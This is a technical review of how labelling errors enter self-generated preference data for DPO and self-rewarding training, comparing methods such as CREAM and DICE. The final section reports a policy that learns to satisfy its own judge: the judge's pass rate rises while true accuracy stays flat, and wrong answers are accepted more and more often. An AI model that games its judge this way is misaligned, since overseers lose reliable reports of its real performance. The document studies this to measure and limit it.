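# Inherited labelling errors in self-generated preference data, and how the choice of response pairs can limit them

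## How preference pairs are made and how their labels go wrong

Preference optimization comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already write fluent answers. It trains the model to favour the answers that people prefer. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). The responses can come from people or from other models, but developers often sample both from the model they are training and use another model to label them. This is cheap and keeps the data close to what the model writes.

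Some labels are wrong. Training on them passes the errors on to the model, which then writes the next batch of responses. An error passed on in this way is an inherited error. The developer's choice of which two responses to pair can make inherited errors more or less common.

### The loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy, meaning the language model in training seen as a source of responses, answers each prompt several times. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
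2. The developer picks two of the answers to form a pair, at random or by some rule.
3. A labeller decides which of the two is better. The labeller may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to give a response a score that predicts preference), a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) or the policy itself.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO itself needs no reward model, though the labeller in step 3 may be one.
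5. The updated policy answers a new set of prompts, and the round starts again.

A pair is self-generated if both responses come from the policy or a recent version of it. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the current policy, not older responses or responses from other models.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how varied the samples are) and grouped them at random into four pairs. They ran the loop once. A developer could instead score all eight responses and keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The same scores would then determine both the choice of pair and its label.

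### From a label to a change in the policy

The usual model of a preference label is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in quality into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The function $r(x,y)$ scores the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability of each label depends only on the difference in quality between the responses. If they are equally good, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds of a correct label by $e$, about 2.7.

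DPO builds its loss on the same formula, but puts a quantity computed from the policy in place of $r$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $D$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The policy gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is high for responses that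 have become more probable since training began. The policy's own reward margin for a pair is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss falls as this margin grows.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of this formula. Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a strength proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the label. A label therefore pushes hardest when the policy gives it a low probability. If the policy already gives 88% to the correct order, a correct label pushes with weight 0.12 and a wrong one with weight 0.88, about seven times as hard. Correct labels then have to outnumber wrong ones by the same ratio to keep the policy at 88%. Over many labels on similar pairs, the pushes balance when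 the probability the policy gives to an order equals the share of labels that favour it, so DPO trains the policy to reproduce the labeller's frequencies, whatever they are.

### Random and systematic error

Random labelling errors don't consistently favour one kind of response, and they are most common when the two responses are about equally good. Systematic errors recur because the labeller favours some feature, such as length or familiar wording, whether or not it makes a response better.

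The Bradley-Terry formula shows how differently these behave. The numbers below are an illustration. They follow from the formula and come from no dataset.

| True quality gap | What the labeller adds | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nothing | 45% |
| 2 | nothing | 12% |
| 0.5 | nothing, since the responses are equally long | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 for the longer response, which is the worse one | 73% |
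| 0.5 | 1.5 for the longer response, which is the better one | 12% |

Pairing responses that differ a lot in quality can reduce random labelling error but increase systematic error. With an unbiased labeller, it cuts the error rate from 45% to 12%. But such responses also tend to differ in length, tone and layout, any of which can sway a biased labeller. Suppose a labeller adds 1.5 points to the longer response. If the shorter response is better by 0.5 points, the labeller scores it 1.0 point lower on average and mislabels the pair 73% of the time, compared with 38% if the responses were equally long.

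As the last row of the table shows, the bias makes the label more likely to be correct when the longer response is the better one. If this is the case in half of the pairs, the overall error rate is 43%, only five points higher than for an unbiased labeller. But the error rate alone does not show that 86% of the wrong labels favour the longer response, whereas an unbiased labeller would split its errors evenly.

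In real data, the rate of random error varies from pair to pair, as the formula predicts. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM. Hardly any annotator would mislabel that pair. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and reasonable annotators disagree about which is better.

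### Why more data helps with one and not the other

Suppose a developer collects 101 independent labels for the pair of equal length and takes the majority. Each label is wrong 38% of the time, but the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the labeller is length-biased and the better response is shorter, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. More labels measure the labeller's preference more precisely, but the labeller prefers the worse response. The same happens in DPO, where similar pairs across a dataset serve as repeated labels. As the amount of data grows, the policy's margin for the better response approaches +0.5 when the lengths are equal and −1.0 when the better response is shorter and the labeller is length-biased.

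Averaging out random errors still takes a lot of data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a family of losses that includes DPO, with labels that flip at random with probability $\epsilon$. When the model's internal representation separates the two classes of examples poorly, the number of samples that keeps the policy accurate grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. By that formula, going from 10% to 40% wrong labels takes 16 times as much data, and going from 10% to 45% takes 64 times as much. When the classes are well separated, a moderate error rate does almost no harm. Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the set whose positive and negative statements were further apart in the model's representation.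 These results are for training on a fixed dataset and don't cover what happens when the policy generates the next one.

For human labellers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction in Bradley-Terry terms. They let the quality score depend on the rater's state, such as strain after long exposure to distressing material. If the effects of these states are independent and centred on a stable preference, they add noise that averages out as labels accumulate. If the effects persistently shift ratings in one direction, the shift remains after aggregation, even when every rater works independently. Correlation between raters worsens the problem by reducing the effective number of independent labels. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. As far as the paper reports, nobody has yet measured such a shift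 in this kind of preference data.

A bias can also enter without anybody misjudging a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study datasets in which the larger of two fixed models always writes the chosen response and the smaller one always writes the rejected response. Take some irrelevant feature, say bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that contain it. Someone who guesses the label from the bullet points alone will be right with probability

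$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller in 30%, that is 75%. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so a larger dataset leaves the shortcut exactly as useful as before. Drawing responses from many models weakens it, because the model that likes bullet points then no longer always supplies the chosen response. (If better models really do use more bullet points on average, some of the correlation remains.)

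### How often labels are wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labeller | Samples | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
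| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier's predictions confidently contradict it, and no person checked the flagged labels. The paper also uses single responses marked good or bad, whereas most preference optimization compares two responses to the same prompt. A response that was only slightly worse than an excellent one may look mislabelled as bad when judged alone, even though the comparison was right. This could inflate the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of comparisons.

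The low figures are, if anything, more doubtful, because a consistent bias can go undetected. If a judge always favours long answers, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to favour them too and will not flag those labels as errors. UltraFeedback's 6% may therefore reflect its labeller's consistency more than its accuracy. Curci and colleagues cite work in which length, formatting and similarity between judge and generator all sway judges. Pan and colleagues note more generally in *CleanRM* that error rates usually cannot be identified from the labels alone, so they add a small set of clean labels for calibration.

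The other common method compares labels with a trusted reference, such as the preferences of domain experts. In figures that Gao and colleagues collected from earlier studies in 2024, crowd workers disagreed with the reference in 19–37% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and language-model judges disagreed in 15–34%. Reward models were wrong 21–37% of the time across four datasets. For HH-RLHF, Im and Li cite an estimate of roughly 25–30%, at least nine points below the Cleanlab figure for the same dataset. A quarter of the labels in a typical comparison dataset may well be wrong, but that figure seems uncertain by more than ten points.

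Comparing labels with a reference also makes it possible to check whether the disagreements share a direction. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators rather than language models, did this for labels from a vision-language model. The labels agreed with human preference 80% of the time. The remaining 20% turned out to be systematic, and the paper treats them as a different problem from randomly flipped labels. Language judges may not err in the same proportions, but the result shows that the errors in a set of labels with 80% accuracy need not be random.

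### What wrong labels do to DPO

To measure how labelling errors affect training, Gao and colleagues treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on labelled pairs of its own responses for summarization and dialogue, and measured how often the trained model's response beat that of the starting model. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons, and training did harm only at 50%.

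The paper tested three ways of corrupting labels: flips at a fixed rate, flips that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and labels from a reward model with Gaussian noise added to its scores. All three did similar harm at equal error rates, so the paper concludes that the rate matters and the type does not. This holds for the types tested but should not be extended to bias, because none of the three favours a feature such as length, and all are therefore random error in the sense used here. Leaving out pairs labelled with low confidence helped against some types of noise, but keeping the policy closer to the reference model did not help.

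Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the pair. They computed a flip probability from features such as the length of the responses and the gap between them, and flipped the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8. They trained Pythia-1B (1 billion parameters) with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy as the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. Accuracy fell from 62% with 10% of the labels flipped to 52% with 40% flipped. On HH Golden, a dataset with a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, it fell from 99% with no flips to 59% with 40% flipped. The model's responses got worse sooner on HH Golden, where their win rate against the starting model dropped from 87% to 34% with 10% of the labels flipped. Win rates on UltraFeedback did not decline steadily. Llama-3.1-8B was less affected, with 74% accuracy at 20% flips and 65% at 40%.

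These errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The paper's method estimates a flip probability for each pair and uses it to correct the loss. With 40% of the labels flipped, it kept accuracy at 71% on UltraFeedback and 99% on HH Golden. These results are impressive, but the test somewhat favours the method because the simulated flips and the correction use the same family of features. The features also don't depend on the order of the responses, so they capture a difference in length but not which response is longer. The simulated flips therefore don't consistently reward long answers. A real length bias would, and it would be harder to distinguish from a legitimate preference for detail.

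### What carries over to the next round

Both experiments trained the policy once. In the full loop, the policy that absorbed the errors also generates the next responses. At the exact optimum of the DPO loss, one round multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores from the labeller. The length-biased labeller described earlier scores the longer, worse response 1.0 higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Gao and colleagues used, the odds of the longer response rise by a factor of 7.4. If each later round takes the new policy as its reference model, the factor applies again, and after three rounds the odds have risen by a factor of about 400. An unbiased labeller would have cut the odds to 0.37 of their former value in each round. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the size of these numbers means little, but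 the errors do compound. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on merging the models from successive rounds, says that errors from label noise in general can accumulate because each round updates the reference model.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) shows some sign of this drift. In its sample outputs, a model trained by repeated rounds of DPO tends to give longer responses, with more information than the question calls for. A length bias would produce this pattern, but a handful of examples is weak evidence, and longer answers may have other causes.

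As the policy drifts toward longer answers, short, good ones become rare among the samples for a prompt, and a developer cannot use them in pairs once the policy stops producing them. If all the samples become long, the lengths within pairs differ less and the bias has less effect on the labels, but by then the policy has already learned it. A separate labeller with fixed parameters applies the same bias in every round, so a developer could find it once with an outside check and correct for it. In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own responses, so each round of training also changes the labeller, and a preference for long answers picked up in one round can bias the labels in the next.

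## A model that labels its own responses

Early advocates of self-rewarding training expected the labeller to improve along with the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a separate reward model stops improving once its own training ends. Grading an answer also involves following instructions, so a policy that learns to follow instructions better might also learn to grade better.

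The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times from 0 to 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average of the three grades was the response's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, which the researchers dropped if the scores were equal.

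To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The policy won 9.94% of the comparisons before preference training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. These win rates are not length-controlled, so longer answers may explain part of the rise. They also report that the policy's grading improved. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the policy grade solutions step by step.

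### Ranking responses by the implicit reward

Smaller models are worse at grading. When Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, let models of about 7 billion parameters label pairs by prompted grading, the models got worse after a single round. CREAM (consistency regularized self-rewarding language model) therefore ranks responses by the implicit reward, which needs no grading prompt. Only the order matters for a ranking, so the constant $\beta$ drops out:

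$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the initial model before any fine-tuning. Each round runs as follows.

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The algorithm ranks them by $r_t$. The top response becomes the chosen one and the bottom response the rejected one.
3. It ranks the same five responses again by $r_{t-1}$, the implicit reward of the previous round's policy.
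4. It compares the two rankings by Kendall's tau. Five responses form ten pairs, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by ten.
5. It converts $\tau$ to $(\tau+1)/2$, the share of pairs in the same order, and averages this share over all prompts. The average is the consistency rate $C$.
6. The policy trains on each pair twice, once with the label as given and once with the label reversed, with weights $C$ and $1-C$:

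$$L = C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

Suppose the current policy ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E and the previous policy ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings differ on two of the ten pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.6 and the consistency for this prompt is 0.8. If every prompt gave the same result, the label "A is better than E" would get a weight of 0.8 and its reverse 0.2.

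With CREAM's loss, the gradient from a label scales with $C-p$ instead of $1-p$, where $C$ is the consistency rate and $p$ is the policy's own probability for the label. Training therefore stops raising the policy's reward margin once $p$ reaches $C$. The margin settles at about 1.0 when $C$ is 0.73 and about 2.4 when $C$ is 0.92, whereas an ordinary label would keep raising it. If $C$ is above one half, a wrong label still moves the policy in the wrong direction, but not as far as an ordinary label would.

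When the policy labels its first round of responses, it has had no preference training, only supervised fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written answers. Its implicit reward measures how much this fine-tuning raised the probability of a response, so the labels favour responses that resemble those answers. Some of that resemblance will be in quality and some in style, and any labelling errors that come from style will be systematic.

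### What CREAM gained

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 for two rounds and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K (math word problems).

| Model | Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | policy, plain | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
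| Llama-2 | policy, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama-2 | external reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3 | policy, plain | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3 | policy, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3 | external reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

For Llama-2, CREAM prevented a collapse but improved the starting model by only 1.2 points, while external labels improved it by 10. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of external labelling, because the external labeller also had access to the correct answers for the benchmarks' training questions. Still, the same policy gained far more from better labels than from more cautious use of its own.

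On Llama-3, CREAM beat the external labeller by 1.25 points, which is surprising because it uses no outside information. Nearly all of this lead came from GSM8K, where the externally labelled model fell from 80.82% to 76.04% in the second round. On the other four benchmarks, the two averages are almost the same (83.8% and 83.6%). The result shows that CREAM's labels were good enough for Llama-3, but it is weak evidence that they were better than the external labels.

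The difference between plain self-rewarding and CREAM is clearer in a longer run. Over five rounds of preference training on Llama-3, plain self-rewarding's benchmark accuracy peaked at 80.99% after the first round and then fell every round, ending at 68.59%. CREAM's peaked at 83.65% after the third round and ended at 82.73%. The plain version's decline is consistent with compounding errors, but it could also have other causes, such as overfitting.

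### Whether agreement indicates accuracy

CREAM assumes that successive models rank responses the same way when the label is reliable. This is plausible for random error. If two responses are about equally good, small changes in the policy will flip their order from one round to the next, and the low agreement will show that they are nearly tied.

Checking the current policy's labels against the previous policy's fails when both share an error. For example, the labeller in the first section adds 1.5 points to the longer response. If the previous policy has this bias and the current policy trained on its labels, both will rank the longer response first, and their agreement will count as evidence for the wrong label. Successive policies are unusually likely to share errors because each one learns from the labels of the one before. Wang and colleagues note that successive models tend to behave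 alike for this reason, and argue from this that $C$ will rarely fall to zero.

The paper's measurements show that agreement between successive models can be much higher than their accuracy. By the second comparison of successive models, CREAM's consistency rate on Llama-3 had reached 0.92. Yet its accuracy in ordering pairs with known labels was at most about 70%, both on self-generated pairs and on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It was still more accurate than plain self-rewarding.

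Some arithmetic shows what this gap implies. Suppose two successive models each order 70% of pairs correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs, and only 16% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. If they agree on 92% of pairs, they must make most of their errors together, and 28% of the agreed labels are wrong. Keeping only the agreed labels would then lower the error rate from 30% to 28%. (The two measurements come from different sets of pairs, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

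Consistency can also rise because the policy changes less. A policy that learned nothing in a round would agree perfectly with its predecessor. CREAM's loss limits how far each label moves the policy, so consistency should rise somewhat whether or not the labels improve. At the first comparison, the consistency rate was 0.39 for plain self-rewarding and 0.73 for CREAM. The difference shows that CREAM made the rankings more stable. It does not show that they became more correct, although the measured accuracy suggests that they did somewhat.

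The figure of 0.39, which Wang and colleagues call acceptable, is odd because two unrelated rankings would agree on half of the pairs. It also appears elsewhere in the paper as the average consistency of CREAM's own training data in the first round, which is hard to reconcile with 0.73. If CREAM did train with a weight of 0.39, the reversed labels had the larger weight, 0.61, and the loss favoured the response that the policy ranked last. But accuracy rose in that round, which is hard to explain if the original labels were mostly right and training mostly reversed them.

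The way the algorithm handles the first round may explain why the first consistency rate is so low. In that round the previous model is the initial model, whose implicit reward relative to itself is zero for every response, so the algorithm ranks responses by the initial model's plain log-probability instead. The current policy's implicit reward subtracts that same log-probability, so a response with a high log-probability can rank high under the initial model and low under the current policy. If so, the first consistency rate is weak evidence of the quality of the labels.

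### One weight for every pair

Wang and colleagues describe CREAM as learning less from pairs on which successive models disagree. The published algorithm cannot do this, because it averages consistency over the whole dataset before training and softens every label by the same amount. Doubtful pairs therefore have as much influence as clear ones. For example, if a dataset has two prompts, and the rankings agree on 90% of the pairs for one and 50% for the other, both training pairs get a weight of 0.7, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

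Separate weights would have made little difference after the first round. In the second round, 95% of prompts had a consistency of 0.8 or more, so the measure barely distinguished between prompts, even though 30% or more of the labels may have been wrong. The two models agreed less often on the pair that mattered for training, ranking the same responses best and worst for only 59% of prompts.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced CREAM's measured consistency rate with a constant chosen by trial from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Llama-2 then ended at 49.95%, compared with 50.51% for CREAM and 40.08% for plain self-rewarding. A generic penalty for moving away from the reference model brought it to 48.08%. Both simpler restraints therefore prevented most of the damage on Llama-2.

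Llama-3 gained more from the measured rate, with 83.37% against 81.29% for the constant. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, this difference must come from the weight's value and its change between rounds, not from telling good pairs from bad ones. Two points is a lot for those causes to explain, given that the candidate constants included 0.7 and 0.9. The averages also have no error bars.

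Comparing the policy with an external model should reveal more errors than comparing it with its predecessor, because the external model is less likely to share the policy's errors. The paper tested this for one round, using the external reward model only to set the weight. The average over the five benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 50.2% for Llama-2 but stayed about the same for Llama-3 (81.7% and 81.6%). The results are consistent with the argument for Llama-2, the weaker model, but inconclusive for Llama-3.

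In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B by self-rewarding and used the model to label each pair in two ways, by prompted grading and by implicit reward. The two labels conflicted on about half of the pairs in every round, as often as random labels would. One label must be wrong whenever they conflict, so the average accuracy of the two methods cannot have been above 75%. If their errors were independent, at least one method was no better than chance.

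They train only on pairs for which both labels agree, so they judge each pair separately, whereas CREAM uses a single weight. They report a gain of 14 points in length-controlled win rate. But the method also adds a penalty for disagreement to the loss, which trains the two signals to match. The more they agree because of this penalty, the less their agreement shows about the label. Agreement also doesn't remove biases that the two signals share. Both tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers had to add a separate length penalty.

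### Correcting a known bias

Length is easy to measure, so a developer can correct for it without knowing which labels are wrong. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length in a method called DICE. Like CREAM, DICE labels pairs by implicit reward, but it starts from a policy already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The first self-generated labels therefore draw on actual preference labels, not only on the style of seed answers.

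For each prompt the policy writes 16 responses, and DICE scores them by

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ sets the penalty. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DICE picks the $\alpha$ that brings the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses closest to zero. Without the penalty, the chosen responses in the first round were 1,031 characters longer on average. With $\alpha = 0.023$ they were 21 characters shorter.

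The length penalty addresses a systematic labelling error before the policy can inherit it. But it assumes that a fair labeller would show no preference for length on average. If the better answers to some prompts are longer, the penalty will create new errors on those prompts. A zero average can also hide a preference for long answers on some prompts and for short ones on others. The penalty does not correct for preferences in tone, layout or familiar phrasing, except where these correlate with length.

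The second part of DICE is replay. In each round, half of the pairs come from the UltraFeedback data that trained the starting policy, and the other half are self-generated. This limits the drift that arises when a policy learns only from its own labels. Replay also affects the next round's labels, because DICE measures the implicit reward relative to the policy from the round before. The labels in round two therefore depend on what the policy learned in round one. Without replay, it would have learned in that round only from its own labels, including the incorrect ones.

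A language model produced the preference labels in the replayed UltraFeedback data (see the table in the first section), although Chen and colleagues call the data human preferences. Replay keeps the policy close to an outside labeller's preferences, but it does not remove that labeller's biases. The starting policy learned from the same labels, so replay would reinforce any bias the policy inherited from them.

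After two rounds, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Yuan and colleagues' prompted grading raised the same models to only 14.14% and 21.80%. Chen and colleagues suspect that its scale of 0 to 5 is too coarse to separate responses that are all fairly good. They tuned one training setting for every method on the same benchmark, which may inflate the figures a little. A second benchmark with a different judge also showed large gains.

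The ablation on Zephyr-7B separates the two parts after one round:

| Length penalty | Replay | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 13.32% | 2,570 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | none | 18.88% | 2,109 |
| none | half of the pairs | 15.92% | 2,600 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | half of the pairs | 19.03% | 1,848 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | half of the pairs | 14.91% | 1,185 |

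Most of the gain came from the length penalty. Replay helped by itself, but added only 0.15 points on top of the penalty. Replay may help more in later rounds, when there has been more time for drift. Over two rounds, an equal mix did best of the five the researchers tried. Doubling the penalty lost most of the gain, probably because the labels then favoured short answers over good ones. A correction for length should also look best on length-controlled win rate. On the raw win rate, the penalty with replay scored slightly lower than replay alone (17.67% against 19.08%).

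DICE's labels still contained many errors. On 500 pairs from the first round, the implicit reward agreed with the labels of GPT-4o, another language model, 69.8% of the time. Agreement was 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preference pairs. The test somewhat favours the implicit reward, because DICE had used it to pick each pair from 16 candidates, choosing responses whose scores differed widely. GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Even so, 69.8% is close to CREAM's ceiling of about 70%, and Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

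### Tests on newer models

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested plain self-rewarding and CREAM on four models, mostly newer than those in the CREAM paper but no larger (3 to 8 billion parameters). To measure label quality directly, they had each policy judge its own responses to safety-related prompts as safe or unsafe, and had GPT-5 judge the same responses. They call the share of matching verdicts self-reward fidelity. This measure covers single responses, so it differs from the accuracy of labels on pairs.

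Three of the four models improved under plain self-rewarding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses that GPT-5 judged safe rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, and fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. This supports the idea that a policy can become a better labeller as it trains. Llama-3.2-3B began with a fidelity of only 71.8%, and its share of safe responses collapsed from 88.6% to 45.4%. CREAM limited the collapse, but the share still fell to 56.4%.

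CREAM also seems to help less when the labels are already good. Qwen-3-4B began with a fidelity of 89.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Its score on the test rose from 62.4% to 69.6% with plain self-rewarding and to 69.8% with CREAM.

To find out how many errors the loop tolerates, Zhu and colleagues randomly flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts. With an initial fidelity of 80.6%, the share of safe responses rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds, while with 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. In the experiment described in the first section, Gao and colleagues saw gains from a single round of training even with 45% of the labels wrong. The two error rates measure different things, but the contrast suggests that repeated self-labelling is more fragile than training once with a fixed labeller.

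In a control experiment, the researchers used a frozen copy of the initial model to label the responses, so only the policy changed. The self-labelling and frozen-judge versions shared the same first update. At an initial fidelity of 72.1%, the share of safe responses then fell by a further 12.8 points when the policy labelled itself and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. The wrong labels directly caused only about half a point of harm in the first round. Nearly all of the damage came afterwards, because the labeller was getting worse.

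Freezing the judge gives slightly worse results when the labels are good. Without added errors, Llama-3.1-8B ended at about 91.5% with the frozen judge, compared with 92.2% when it labelled itself, and the judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues also tried an intermediate approach that weakens the part of each update that would change the policy's verdicts on 16 fixed responses. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's final share of safe responses from 45.4% to 84.4%, still a little below the starting value, and lowered the share for the other three models by at most 0.3 points.

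The added errors in these experiments were random flips, so the thresholds may not hold for a consistent bias. But fidelity can reveal a bias that successive policies share, which can't be detected from their agreement with each other, and estimating it takes few outside labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, estimates from 32 outside labels averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 91.1% for the full evaluation. With 256 labels, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points. However, the outside labeller must not have the same bias, and another language model may well have it.

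## Self-judging checked against known answers

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to audit self-judging without relying on another language model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used such problems to test whether a policy trained on its own verdicts becomes more accurate or only better at satisfying its judge.

The main policy was Qwen-3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K. Each round ran as follows.

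1. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
3. An accepted answer became the chosen response and a rejected answer to the same problem became the rejected response.
4. The policy trained on these pairs by DPO.

Zhou calls the judge's verdicts rewards, but training used them only to label pairs. The audit used 1,319 separate test problems, whose correct answers played no part in judging or training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy barely changed (0.209 before, 0.202 after). Over five rounds, measured on 128 problems, the judge's pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

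An accuracy of 0.20 is very low for this model. Zhou produced it on purpose by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and requiring a fixed output format, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when the policy could reason, and slightly negative on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
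|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen-3-4B, variant of GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The headline gap therefore comes from a stress test and does not estimate the gap in ordinary training. But a small model can have low accuracy on a hard task even when it reasons. With reasoning on, Qwen-3-1.7B solved only 30% of a set of recent coding problems, and its judge overestimated that figure by 27.5 points before any training.

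### The bound on the gap

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is $p = at + (1-a)f$, so

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

Before training, Qwen-3-4B's judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Training hardly changed the acceptance rate for correct answers but raised the rate for wrong ones to about 90%.

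In this form, the bound only restates that a pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou describes it that way. A version that uses the accuracy before training could fail if accuracy fell. The table is more informative about how close the gap came to its maximum. For both models, the gap reached over 90% of its maximum with reasoning suppressed and about half with reasoning.

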